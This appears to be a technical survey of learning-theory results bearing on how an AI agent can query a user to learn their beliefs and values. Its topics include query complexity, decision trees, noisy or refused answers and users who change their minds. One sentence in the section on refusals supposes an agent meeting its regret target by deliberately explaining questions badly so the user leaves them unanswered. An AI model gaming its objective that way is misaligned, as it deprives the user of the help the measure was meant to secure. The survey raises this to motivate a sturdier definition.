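If users can't report numbers well, an agent could ask which of two events they think is more likely and work out the probabilities from their answers. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024) does this for an expert's beliefs about several quantities at once, such as the age, size and occupancy of houses. Such beliefs include correlations, which people are known to be bad at estimating directly.

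The expert sees a few possible cases and picks the most probable, or ranks them all. Mikkola and colleagues assume that the expert compares the logarithms of the probabilities, each with some random error added. For two cases with probabilities p > q, their model gives the chance of picking the less probable one as

½ (q/p)^s,

where s measures the expert's precision. This makes mistakes useful. If the expert never made any, the answers would reveal only the order of the probabilities, and 0.6 against 0.4 would look the same as 0.9 against 0.1. With a known s, the frequency of mistakes reveals the ratio. With an unknown s it does not, because an expert who believes 0.8 and 0.2 with s = 1 picks the wrong case one time in eight, and so does an expert who believes 2/3 and 1/3 with s = 2.

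The agent can avoid this ambiguity by asking the user to compare an event with one whose probability is known. For example, it can ask whether rain is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red. If it changes the number of red balls after each answer and the user makes no mistakes, seven questions are enough to find the user's probability to within 0.01. A single good belief query would provide the same number.

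Mikkola and colleagues represent complicated beliefs with a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that stretches and bends a simple bell-shaped distribution into other shapes. When the expert has given few answers, a flow tends to pile up probability on a few points or scatter it far from any of them. They counter this with a prior that favours placing probability near the cases the expert picked.

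The simulations used artificial distributions over 2 to 20 quantities, with 100 rankings per quantity, each of five cases. The flow came much closer to the true distribution than a model that treated the quantities as independent and bell-shaped. In one test with ten quantities, the flow's error was 2.60 and the other model's was 7.31, measured by how far probability would have to move to turn the estimate into the true distribution.

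They also asked a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, 220 ranking questions about Californian houses. The recovered distribution resembled real housing data. This suggests that the method gives sensible results, but nobody had an independent record of the model's beliefs to check whether it had recovered them, and no humans took part.

*Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses the same problem using comparisons of two cases. Pairs are the easiest questions for a user to answer, but they give less accurate results than rankings. When Mikkola and colleagues asked 100 questions about six quantities, the error was 2.69 with pairs, 1.46 with rankings of five and 1.04 with rankings of ten.

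## How many questions are needed

Value of information can help an agent decide whether to ask its next question, but it doesn't give the total number of questions needed for a good decision. Active learning theory is largely about that total, called the *query complexity*. To apply the theory, suppose every query in the reduced game is good, so each question gets an exact number in reply. The agent knows the set H of hypotheses, which includes the user's beliefs h∗, so its only remaining problem is to choose its questions well.

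### Three simple bounds

Asking for the expected reward of every action takes as many queries as there are actions. This works even if h∗ is not in H, as long as the agent can ask about each action.

The number of hypotheses also limits the agent to at most |H| − 1 useful questions. A query *separates* two hypotheses if they predict different answers to it. An exact answer rules out every hypothesis that predicts a different one, so a query that separates any of the surviving hypotheses removes at least one. If no query separates the remaining hypotheses, the agent has to choose the action that does best on average across them.

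Both limits are very high when there are many actions and many hypotheses. A better one uses the fact that expected values are linear: the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. Suppose that, for every action a and every h in H,

E(r(a); h) = c(a) + λ₁(a)E(σ(q₁); h) + … + λ_d(a)E(σ(q_d); h),

and the agent knows all the numbers c(a) and λⱼ(a). Then the answers to the d queries q₁, …, q_d determine the expected reward of every action, so d queries are enough.

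For example, a robot might be choosing among 1,000 planting plans. It knows what the seeds for each plan would cost and how many roses, how many vegetables and how much mowing noise the plan would produce, but not how much the user cares about roses, vegetables and noise. Three questions about those values settle the choice. If the quantities are uncertain too, and the user thinks they are connected with the values, as in the fertiliser example, the robot has to ask about quantities multiplied by values. There may be as many of these products as plans.

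The linear method also tolerates small errors in the answers. If each answer is off by at most τ, the robot's estimate for a plan is off by at most τ times the sum of the absolute values of that plan's λ's. The plan with the highest estimate is then worse than the best plan by at most twice the largest error in any plan's estimate. For example, if the absolute values of each plan's λ's add up to at most 1, answers accurate to within 0.05 keep this loss to at most 0.1.

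### Eight hypotheses and three ways of asking

Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses and eight actions. Action i pays 1 under hypothesis i and 0 under the others.

If the agent asks for the expected reward of one action at a time, an answer of 1 ends the search and an answer of 0 removes one hypothesis. After seven zeros only one hypothesis is left, so the agent needs at most seven questions. The average number of questions is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7)/8 = 4.375.

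It could instead ask for the expected total reward of actions 1 to 4. The answer is 1 or 0, and either way four hypotheses remain. Two more questions of this kind leave one hypothesis.

Or it could ask for the expected value of r(1) + 2r(2) + 3r(3) + … + 8r(8). The answer is the number of the correct hypothesis.

| What the agent asks about | Most questions | Average | Most questions with 1,024 hypotheses | Error it can tolerate, as a share of the scale |
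|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 7 | 4.375 | 1,023 | Just under 1/2 |
| Half of the remaining actions | 3 | 3 | 10 | Just under 1/2 |
| The weighted sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | Just under 1/14 |

The rows differ only in the question language; the user, the hypotheses and the rewards are the same in each. A correct formula for query complexity must therefore depend on Q and σ as well as on the numbers of actions and hypotheses.

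The weighted-sum trick works for any finite H, provided that the agent may ask about any weighted sum of the quantities on some list and that any two hypotheses predict different values for at least one of those quantities. If the agent draws the weights at random from a continuous range, two given hypotheses predict the same answer only when the weights satisfy one particular linear equation, which has probability zero. Because H contains finitely many pairs, a single random question separates them all with probability one, and one exact answer identifies h∗.

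No real user could give such a precise answer. With 1,024 hypotheses, the weighted sum fails if the error reaches 1/2,046 of the scale. A user who rounds to the nearest 10 per cent has only 11 possible answers, so k questions can distinguish at most 11ᵏ hypotheses. Distinguishing 1,000 hypotheses therefore takes at least three questions.

The same counting argument gives an impossibility result of the kind Kosoy asked for. Suppose there are n equally likely hypotheses, each with its own action that gives a reward of 1 under that hypothesis and 0 under the others, and each question has at most b possible answers. After k questions, the agent has one of at most bᵏ records of answers. It chooses one action for each record, and each action is right under only one hypothesis, so its expected reward is at most bᵏ/n. Yes-or-no questions that halve the set of remaining hypotheses reach this limit.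 With eight hypotheses, they give expected rewards of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 after zero, one, two and three questions. Asking about one action at a time gives an expected reward of only (k + 1)/8 after k questions.

The weighted sum also depends on H being finite. Suppose there are eight possible worlds, action i has reward 1 only in world i, and the user may assign the worlds any probabilities p₁, …, p₈. Since these add up to 1, seven exact answers determine them, but six are not always enough, whichever weighted sums the agent asks about. Suppose the first six answers match those of a user who thinks all eight worlds equally likely. Six linear equations in seven unknowns leave at least a line of possible beliefs through this uniform belief. Moving one way along the line raises some probabilities and lowers others, and moving the other way does the reverse, so the best action depends on the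 direction.

### Angluin's queries and the teaching dimension

In 1988 Dana Angluin described two kinds of question for learning an unknown function. In a *membership query*, the learner picks an input and receives the function's value for it. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete candidate for the function and receives either confirmation that the candidate is right or an input where it is wrong.

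Belief queries are membership queries. Each hypothesis h defines a function that maps each query q to the number E(σ(q); h), and the user's answer is the value of the true function at q. But the classic theory is mostly about functions whose values are yes or no. Its lower bounds are based on how much a yes-or-no answer can reveal, so they don't apply to an agent that receives exact numbers.

The reduced game has nothing like an equivalence query, though one would sometimes help a great deal. In the eight-hypothesis example, the agent could propose that the user expects no reward from any action. The only possible correction is to name the action the user expects to be rewarded, so one reply can replace seven. More generally, when answers are yes or no, the agent can propose the majority answer among the remaining hypotheses for every question, and any correction eliminates at least half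 of them. People often correct each other this way, but to confirm a candidate, the user would have to check every belief in it, which is impossible for beliefs about a whole environment. The surprises in repeated inverse reinforcement learning are a more practical version, because the human checks only one proposed policy.

Suppose a teacher who knows h∗ picks the shortest list of membership queries whose answers fit h∗ and no other hypothesis. The *teaching dimension* is the length of this list for the hypothesis that is hardest to teach. It is a lower bound on the number of queries an agent needs, in the worst case, to be certain of h∗, because the teacher could also use any list that made the agent certain.

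This limit can be far too low. When the agent asks about one action at a time in the eight-hypothesis example, the teaching dimension is 1, because a teacher would go straight to the rewarded action. In 1995 Hegedűs introduced an *extended* teaching dimension for functions with yes-or-no values. It also covers sets of answers that no hypothesis matches completely, and counts the questions needed until at most one hypothesis still fits. In the example, the hardest case is a no to every question, which takes seven questions to leave one hypothesis. Hegedűs gave an algorithm that needs at most on the order of this dimension times log |H| questions, as Amin, Kearns and Syed recount in *Bandits, Query Learning, and the Haystack Dimension* (2010).

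Both dimensions measure how hard it is to identify h∗, which the agent may not need to do. If watering is best under every hypothesis, the agent needs no questions, however large the teaching dimension is. We can adapt the lower bound by requiring only that the teacher's answers leave hypotheses that share a best action. Even then, the bound applies only to an agent that must be certain, and Kosoy's goal is a high reward on average, which allows guessing.

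### Binary search when no question splits evenly

In *generalized binary search*, the agent asks the question that divides the probability of the remaining hypotheses most evenly. Sometimes every available question divides it very unevenly, for example when the agent can ask about only one action at a time. Theorists therefore compare a method with the best possible strategy for the same set of questions. They call that strategy an *optimal decision tree*, because each answer leads to a branch with its own next question.

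Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, allow any prior, a different cost for each question and any number of possible answers. Their method picks the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses per unit of cost. In the eight-hypothesis example, a question about one action eliminates 1.75 hypotheses on average, a halving question eliminates 4, and the weighted sum eliminates 7. They prove that the method's expected cost is at most 8(1 + ln |H|) times the lowest possible.

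Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, chooses questions in batches instead. Each batch is a low-cost set of questions that together split the hypotheses into fairly small groups. The worst-case cost is at most 3.65 log₂ |H| times the optimum, and the average cost is at most 7.3 log₂ |H| times the optimum. The average-cost guarantee is better than Zhuo and Nagarajan's only when there are at most 23 hypotheses, but their theorem doesn't cover worst-case cost.

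Such guarantees are weak for small problems. With eight hypotheses, Zhuo and Nagarajan's factor is about 25, but seven questions are always enough. With a billion hypotheses, the factor is about 174, while the simple bound is nearly a billion questions.

These theorems apply only when each hypothesis predicts one known answer to every question, as it does in the reduced game when all queries are good. Part of the gap they leave comes from the difficulty of computing the best strategy. An agent with unlimited computing power could find the optimal tree, but approximating it to within a factor smaller than about ln |H| is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do so in general unless P = NP.

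### Diminishing returns

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, gave a general reason why choosing questions greedily works. Let f measure the agent's progress, and let Δ(q | ψ) be the expected increase in f from asking q after the answers ψ. Then f is *adaptive submodular* if

Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and possibly more. In other words, a question never becomes more useful as the agent learns more.

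The number of hypotheses the agent has eliminated has this property if all hypotheses are equally likely. In the example, three halving questions eliminate 4, then 2, then 1. The expected reward does not have it, because the same question adds 1/8 if the agent asks it first, 1/4 if second and 1/2 if third. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for an agent that greedily maximises value of information, which is the agent that can stop asking too soon.

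Suppose the agent keeps asking until f reaches its maximum Q, and let η be small enough that any value of f above Q − η means the task is complete. Golovin and Krause originally claimed that greedy questioning needs at most 1 + ln(Q/η) times as many questions as the optimal method. Other researchers found a mistake in the proof, and Golovin and Krause changed the factor to (1 + ln(Q/η))².

In *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024), Harris and Nagarajan showed that the squared bound was wrong too. Their counterexample has four hidden facts, and the agent needs to get one yes. Each of three questions reveals whether at least one of two facts is true, and a fourth question, which has a higher cost, always gets a yes. The best plan begins with two questions that share no facts. The greedy method may begin with the question that shares a fact with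 each of them, and its average cost is then 1.15 times as high. Since Q = η = 1 here, the squared bound would have made the greedy method optimal.

The bound to use now comes from Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*. They proved that the greedy method costs at most

4(1 + ln(Q/η))

times the optimum, under a slightly narrower definition of f that still covers most applications. For identifying one of |H| equally likely hypotheses, this becomes 4(1 + ln(|H| − 1)). It applies to the reduced game under the same conditions as the decision-tree results, but it also measures the cost of identifying h∗ rather than the cost of choosing well.

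### Stopping once the decision is settled

Suppose hypotheses 1 to 4 favour watering and hypotheses 5 to 8 favour waiting. The agent can learn what to do by asking one question, whether the right hypothesis is among the first four. Generalized binary search rates this question and the question of whether the right hypothesis has an odd number equally, because both eliminate four hypotheses. But the agent still wouldn't know whether to water after asking about odd numbers, because two of the remaining hypotheses would favour watering and two would favour waiting.

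*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) deals with this by giving each action a *decision region*, the set of hypotheses under which that action would succeed. The agent stops asking once all the remaining hypotheses lie in one region.

The agent chooses questions by considering every pair of hypotheses that need different actions. An answer eliminates a pair when it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses, and the agent asks the question that it expects to eliminate the most pairs. In the watering example there are 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. Asking whether the correct hypothesis is among the first four eliminates all 16, while asking whether its number is odd eliminates 12.

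Decision regions can overlap, since several actions may be good enough. Suppose watering gives a reward of 0.6, waiting gives 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and the user can accept a loss of up to 0.1. Watering is then acceptable if the user's probability of rain is at most 0.7, and waiting is acceptable if that probability is at least 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.7, both are acceptable. The agent can therefore choose an acceptable action even if the user's answer is off by as much as 0.1, by watering if the answer is below 0.6 and waiting otherwise.

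When regions overlap, each pair among three hypotheses might have an action that suits both, even if no action suits all three. Javdani and colleagues therefore use groups of k hypotheses instead of pairs, where k depends on how much the regions overlap and is 2 if they don't. Each group's weight is the product of its members' probabilities. They tested the method on a search for films in a category the user would like, and on a robot hand that had to locate an object by touch and press a button on it. The robot could stop searching once it knew the object's position accurately enough to press the button.

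They proved that the weight cut so far is adaptive submodular, and concluded that the number of tests is at most k ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the optimum, where p_min is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. This relies on Golovin and Krause's original bound, which contained the mistake. The newer bound corrects it but adds a factor of 4. Since the total weight is at most 1 and any weight still uncut is at least p_min to the power k, the number of tests is at most 4(1 + k ln(1/p_min)) times the optimum.

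Of these methods, this one is closest to what the reduced game requires. If we put a hypothesis in an action's region whenever the action's expected reward is within ε of the best, the agent stops with a subjective regret of at most ε. However, the method still requires certainty, so the agent may keep asking questions to rule out a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million.

### Answers with a margin of error

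In the 1990s Michael Kearns introduced *statistical queries*, which closely resemble belief queries because both return expected values. The learner chooses a *tolerance* τ and a quantity with values between −1 and 1, rather than seeing individual labelled examples. The reply can be any number within τ of the quantity's expected value (*A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity*, 2016). In the reduced game, the user's beliefs h∗ replace the distribution that generates the examples.

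Kearns needed a tolerance because learners estimate averages from samples. According to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), answering k queries within τ, with a chance of failure below δ, takes on the order of log(k/δ)/τ² samples for each query, so halving the error takes four times as much data. An algorithm that can cope with any error up to τ does not depend on any single example, and Kearns showed how to convert it into one that also copes with random label errors. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* also rules out extremely small tolerances by letting 1/τ grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Users need a tolerance because their beliefs aren't accurate to 18 decimal places.

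For example, suppose a garden has 30 switches. The user thinks each one is equally likely to be on or off, independently of the others, and believes that the pump runs exactly when an odd number of the switches in a certain group are on. The robot has to identify the group. There are 2³⁰ possible groups, or about a billion.

If answers are exact, one question is enough. One can ask for the expected value of a quantity that is 2ⁱ⁻¹ when switch i is the only one on and the pump is running, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying that value by 2³⁰ and writing it in binary gives a 1 for each switch in the group and a 0 for every other switch. But the answer would have to be accurate to about one part in 10¹⁸ of the quantity's range.

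Now suppose the robot asks about quantities between −1 and 1 that depend on the switches and the pump, and answers can be off by up to 0.01. The user might always reply with the value the quantity would have if the pump ran at random. Each reply is accurate enough for all but at most 10,000 of the groups. The pump's behaviour under one group is uncorrelated with its behaviour under any other, so the squares of a quantity's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1, and at most 1/0.01² = 10,000 of the correlations can exceed 0.01 in size. Each reply therefore rules out at most 10,000 groups, and in the worst case the robot needs more than 100,000 questions.

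General lower bounds have the same form. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) uses one under which a learner needs more than dτ²/3 queries, where d measures how many nearly uncorrelated hypotheses there are and τ is the tolerance. The theorem requires τ to be at least 2/√d, so it doesn't apply to exact answers, and at the smallest permitted tolerance it guarantees only that the learner needs more than 4/3 of a query. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) gives a different kind of bound for a classification problem, under which the learner must either make exponentially many queries or get extremely accurate answers. Exact answers satisfy the second condition, so these theorems cannot serve as impossibility results for Kosoy's game unless the game is given a tolerance.

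The switch problem also has an easy solution in ordinary conversation. The robot can ask, "If only switch 7 were on, would the pump run?", and 30 such yes-or-no questions reveal the group. The reduced game returns only unconditional expected values, so the robot would have to divide one probability of about a billionth by another, and an error of 0.01 would be far larger than either. A practical question language should therefore let the agent ask about conditional probabilities directly, although this is unnecessary in theory if answers are exact.

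### The nearest solved problems

Nobody seems to have published a solution to Kosoy's problem as she stated it. The closest result, which predates the problem, is by Amin, Kearns and Syed. They studied a learner that tries to find the maximum of an unknown function from a known finite class by asking for its value at chosen points. This is the reduced game with good queries only, in which the agent can ask only what reward the user expects from a particular action.

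Amin and colleagues noticed that a question can help in two ways. The answer may rule out hypotheses, or the question may be about an action that is best under many of them. For any subset of H, the best question is the one that covers the largest share of hypotheses in these two ways under its least helpful answer. Let θ be that share for the subset where it is smallest. The *haystack dimension* is 1/θ. They proved that every algorithm's worst-case expected number of queries is at least one sixth of this dimension, and that a greedy algorithm needs at most about ln |H| times the dimension. Their count stops when the learner asks about a best action. In the reduced game the agent may be able to take that action without asking about it, which saves at most one query.

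In the eight-hypothesis example, each question about an action tests only one hypothesis, so the haystack dimension is 8. We can add three actions whose rewards never exceed 1/2 and encode the number of the right hypothesis in binary. The agent should never take these actions, but asking about all three identifies the best action. Adding them lowers the haystack dimension to between 3 and 6.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension does not measure how many questions are needed, though Kosoy suggested looking for a measure like it. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the hypotheses produce every possible pattern of yes and no. In the original example, no hypothesis rewards two actions, so this dimension is 1 however many actions there are, while the haystack dimension equals the number of actions. (Amin and colleagues give this dimension as 2, but that would require a hypothesis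 that rewards two actions.) If one action is best under every hypothesis, the haystack dimension is 1, but the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension can be arbitrarily large.

*On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) proves that none of the usual kinds of dimension in learning theory can determine how many questions are needed when answers are exact. With these dimensions, a finite set of inputs is enough to show that the dimension is at least d, whatever other inputs exist. Suppose a class has a large dimension, and we add one action whose reward encodes the name of the best action. The dimension is still large because the original inputs are still there, but two questions are now enough. This is the same trick as the weighted sum. The theorem does not apply to the haystack dimension, because that dimension takes every available question into account, including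 the new one.

Brukhim and colleagues also constructed a class in which two questions are always enough, but no fast algorithm can find the best action unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A bound on the number of questions therefore does not guarantee that an agent can work out what to ask.

Infinite sets of hypotheses are harder still. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) notes that the haystack bounds are generally not tight for them. *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* proves that for some infinite classes, the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether the problem is learnable. It also characterises the query complexity when every reward is 0 or 1, using a measure related to the teaching dimension.

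In all this work, the learner asks about the same actions it will choose from. Kosoy's agent can also ask about other things, as can the learner in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (2019). That learner measures x·θ∗ for items x in one set, where θ∗ is an unknown list of numbers, and looks for the item z in another set with the highest z·θ∗. For example, a recommender system might ask about bestsellers in order to recommend obscure books. If the reduced game has finitely many worlds, θ∗ can be the list of probabilities that the user assigns to them. Belief queries then have the form x·θ∗, and expected rewards have the form z·θ∗. The paper proves a lower bound on the number of measurements needed for each particular problem and gives an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors.

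However, its measurements contain random noise that averages out with repetition, while a user who has misjudged a probability will probably give the same wrong number twice. The model also uses no prior over H. Brukhim and colleagues found classes that can be learned from one query when answers are exact but cannot be learned at all when answers are noisy. Theorists are still working on such cases, and *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits*, for example, appeared in May 2026. There is still no theorem for Kosoy's game that combines a separate question language, a prior over the user's beliefs and answers of limited precision, even when every query is good.

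## Refused, changing and contradictory answers

Most of the bounds in the last section assume that the user answers every question and that the answers are correct or nearly correct. Kosoy wants the dialogic design to cope also with users who leave questions unanswered, contradict themselves and change their minds. Learning theorists have studied missing and wrong answers since the early 1990s, mostly for yes-or-no rules. Much less is known about learning from people whose answers change.

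### Questions the user cannot answer

Kosoy suggests two ways to deal with refusals. One is to assume that the questions the user can answer are enough to find a good policy. The other is to lower the target by comparing the agent with one that knows every answer the user could give, instead of one that knows everything the user believes.

In the garden example, where watering gives 0.6 and waiting gives 1 if it rains, an agent that knew the user's beliefs would expect 0.75 on average. If the user cannot answer any question about rain, the agent's best option is to water, which gives 0.6. This is 0.15 below the original target, but the agent has no regret under the weaker target.

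The weaker target needs a careful definition of which questions the user could answer. If only the questions the user did answer counted, an agent could meet the target by explaining its other questions so badly that the user doesn't answer them. It would be safer to count a question as answerable if the user would answer it with at least one possible annotation.

A refusal can also be informative. Suppose the user answers the question about rain nine times in ten if they think rain is likely, but only half the time if they think it unlikely. After a refusal, the probability that they think rain is likely falls from 1/2 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 1/6. In 2016 Songbai Yan, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Tara Javidi studied labellers who may abstain as well as make mistakes. Their algorithm looks for the boundary between two categories, such as soil that needs watering and soil that doesn't. If people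 abstain more often near the boundary, their abstentions help to locate it. The algorithm needs fewer queries when the labeller is better informed or less noisy, even if neither is specified in advance. They proved that its query complexity is nearly optimal under certain technical conditions.

In *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (1994), Angluin and Slonim worked out how many answers can be missing when the learner is trying to learn a type of rule called a monotone DNF formula. For example, a user may believe that a plant thrives if it has any one of m combinations of conditions, such as full sun with daily watering, or shelter with rich soil. There are n possible conditions, and adding one never does harm. The learner can ask whether a plant would thrive under given conditions (a membership query) or propose a complete rule (an equivalence query). For each membership query, the user has a fixed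 probability p of not knowing the answer and never learning it. The user always answers equivalence queries correctly.

If the user answered every question, the learner could start with conditions known to be sufficient and remove them one at a time, keeping each removal only if the user said the plant would still thrive. A refusal does not show whether the removed condition was necessary. Angluin and Slonim's learner therefore tries removing up to d conditions at once. It provisionally adds to its rule every set of conditions the user could not judge, then eliminates the wrong ones using later corrections.

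This search fails only if the user cannot judge any of a large group of cases. If the learner stops more than d removals away from any minimal combination, at least 2^(d+1) − 2 smaller sets within its range were also sufficient, and the user could not judge any of them. When the share of questions the user cannot answer, p, is 1/2, d = 1 is enough to keep the chance of failure at or below p² + p³ + … = 1/2, and the expected number of queries grows only as mn². For any fixed p below 1, the learner finds the rule in polynomial time with high probability, whereas equivalence queries alone would take exponential time. Bshouty and Eiron (2002), in *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer Membership Queries*, extended the result to teachers whose share of answers shrinks towards zero as the problem grows, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial.

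These results depend on the refusals being random. Angluin and Slonim describe a teacher who refuses to answer whenever the first two conditions both hold, which is a quarter of all cases. If every sufficient combination includes both conditions, the membership queries are useless and the learner again needs exponential time. Real users' ignorance is likely to be systematic too. For example, they may know nothing about a plant they have never grown.

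Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, let an adversary choose up to ℓ questions to leave unanswered. They also relaxed the goal, so that the learner only has to be right about cases the user did not refuse to judge. They were motivated by a failed attempt to teach a program to read handwritten digits, in which the program asked people about blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7 and got very inconsistent replies. How the program classifies a blur hardly matters if people can't classify it themselves. With this goal, n(m + ℓ) membership queries and m + 1 equivalence queries are enough to learn the plant rule, so each refusal adds at most n membership queries.

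Refusals can cost far more if the learner must find the exact rule. A general method is to split the learner into two copies at each refusal, one assuming that the answer would have been yes and the other no. If k queries were enough when the user answered everything, Angluin and colleagues proved that this method needs at most

2^ℓ(k − ℓ + 1) + ℓ − 1

queries. For k = 20 and ℓ = 10 this is 11,273. For some classes of rules, nearly as many are unavoidable.

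The relaxed goal resembles Kosoy's weaker target in that neither penalises the learner for what the user can't say. But a robot may still have to act in those cases. For example, it may have to decide whether to fell an old oak when its user can't say how much they would miss the tree.

### Wrong answers

If a user's mistakes are independent, the agent can repeat the question and take the majority answer. If the user is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority of five answers is right 94 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine 98 per cent. Yasubumi Sakakibara turned this idea into a general method in 1991. Repetition doesn't help with *persistent* errors, which people make again because they remember their last answer or because the reason for the mistake is still there.

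Asking other people is another way to get independent answers. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that an agent that keeps sending random comparison queries to noisy teachers will eventually learn the true reward function. The theorem assumes that the agent knows how noisy each teacher is and that they all judge by the same reward function. But a dialogic agent serves one user, and another person's answers are evidence of what that person believes.

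The agent can also ask the same user related questions. Suppose the user expects a reward of a = 0.5 from roses and b = 0.2 from vegetables. The agent asks for a, b, a + b and a + 2b, and the user answers 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, getting only b wrong. No pair of values fits all four answers, and only the true pair fits three of them. The agent can correct any single mistake this way, because two different pairs give the same answer to at most one of the four questions. However, this requires the user to consider each question separately. A user who calculated the last two answers from the first two would say 0.9 and 1.3, and all four answers would then fit the wrong value, b = 0.4.

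In their most demanding model, Angluin and colleagues let an adversary choose a limited number of persistent wrong answers to membership queries. The learner trusts every answer until the reply to an equivalence query contradicts one. It then records the correction permanently and starts again. Each restart corrects one lie, so ℓ lies cause at most ℓ restarts. The method works for any class of rules that the learner could learn efficiently from truthful answers, provided that adding a few exceptions to a rule gives another rule of moderate size in the class. The plant rule does not meet the second condition, so Angluin and colleagues gave a separate algorithm for it.

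Both algorithms depend on correct replies to equivalence queries. Without them, a single lie can prevent the agent from identifying the best action. In the earlier example with eight hypotheses, suppose the agent asks about each action, and the user wrongly answers 0 for the one they expect to be rewarded. The agent then has eight zeros and can tell that one is wrong, but not which, so it knows no more about the best action than when it started. The reduced game avoids this problem because every answer to a good query is true. In practice, a user could correct the agent by objecting to a proposed action, if the objection is reliable.

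Wrong answers can matter less when they concern borderline cases. In *Learning with unreliable boundary queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995) allowed wrong answers near the boundary of a category, assuming that typical examples lie elsewhere. They showed that a learner can still find certain categories, including regions bounded by two flat surfaces. Similarly, if two actions are almost equally good by the user's own beliefs, an error that makes an agent pick the worse one does little harm.

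### Answers that contradict each other

A user says that the chance of rain is 80 per cent and, an hour later, that the chance of a dry day is 55 per cent. These probabilities add up to 135 per cent, so no set of beliefs fits both.

One standard repair is to replace the answers with the pair of numbers that add up to 1 and minimise the sum of the squared changes. This lowers both answers by 17.5 points, to 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. Bruno de Finetti showed that a repair of this kind improves the score under Brier's rule whatever happens. In the example, the total penalty for the two forecasts falls by 0.06125 either way, from 0.3425 to 0.28125 if it rains and from 0.8425 to 0.78125 if it doesn't.

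Neither a better score nor better calibration shows that the new numbers are the user's beliefs. Another natural repair, dividing each answer by 1.35, gives a 59 per cent chance of rain. If watering is worth 0.6, the robot should wait under the first repair but water under the second.

Kosoy's solution is for the agent to explain the contradiction to the user and ask them to resolve it. The agent needn't do this every time. These answers support estimates of the chance of rain from 45 per cent, based on the user's second answer, to 80 per cent. If watering were worth only 0.4, the robot should wait whichever estimate it used, so it would have no reason to ask the user.

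Kosoy also recognises that people's answers may depend on the order of the questions, even when nobody is manipulating them. She argues that if a user's incoherent beliefs have several equally plausible interpretations, learning any one of them should be good enough. This is reasonable if the user would accept the result under each interpretation. In the example, though, the robot loses 0.2 by watering if the user's first answer was right and 0.15 by waiting if the second was, so someone still has to decide which loss to risk.

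### When the user changes their mind

A change of mind causes no difficulty if the user is applying Bayes' rule to new evidence, because their original beliefs already determine how they would respond to it. But people also change their minds for reasons nobody can trace, and then there is no single set of beliefs h∗ against which to measure subjective regret.

Kosoy first proposed that the agent trust later answers over earlier ones and use the commitment mechanism, in which it asks for a firm answer only just before an irreversible step. This gives the user as long as possible to think. The agent also describes the best trade-offs available under each possible answer. If the user later changes a committed answer, the agent can't promise the best outcome overall, but it should still do as well as possible from then on. For example, if the user regrets having a tree felled, the robot can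 plant another.

She later proposed a more general model, in which the user at each moment is a separate player in a game, with one player for every possible history of the agent's actions and observations. Each player chooses only the agent's next action, and judges the results by the user's beliefs and values at that moment. The players are in *equilibrium* when none of them would do better, by their own standards, if they alone chose differently.

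Suppose the robot can fell a tree on Monday or wait until Friday and then decide. Felling the tree is worth 0.5. Keeping it is worth 1 if it is healthy and 0 if it is diseased, and waiting subtracts 0.1. On Monday the user estimates a 40 per cent chance that the tree is healthy.

- If Monday's user expects to know by Friday whether the tree is healthy, waiting is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6. The robot should wait.
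- If Monday's user expects Friday's opinion to be a passing mood, equally likely to favour keeping or felling, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. The robot should fell the tree at once.

The agent can therefore use the user's current beliefs about their future judgement to decide whether to wait or commit. Kosoy concluded that this makes a separate commitment mechanism unnecessary.

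To measure regret, she adds up the *Bellman errors* of the players who actually occur. A player's Bellman error is the value they could expect in equilibrium, minus the value of what the agent did on their turn, assuming equilibrium play afterwards. In the second case above, waiting on Monday has an error of 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. Suppose Friday's user is 90 per cent sure that the tree is healthy, but the robot fells it anyway. That adds an error of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, for a total of 0.55. For a user who updates by Bayes' rule, this measure is the same as subjective regret.

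A long game may have several equilibria, and one may be worse than another for every player. Zero regret in this sense ensures only that the user at any one moment could not have improved the outcome alone.

Each player also has their own reward function and may be unsure what it is, so the model can distinguish learning about one's values from having them changed. Suppose a user wants a lawn on Monday and gravel on Friday. They may have visited a gravel garden and discovered that they would have preferred gravel all along. Monday's player welcomes this discovery because it leads to a better choice by their own reward function. Alternatively, constant advertising may have changed the user's taste, in which case Friday's choice serves a reward function that Monday's player does not share. The equilibrium policy therefore encourages the first kind of change and acts to avoid the second.

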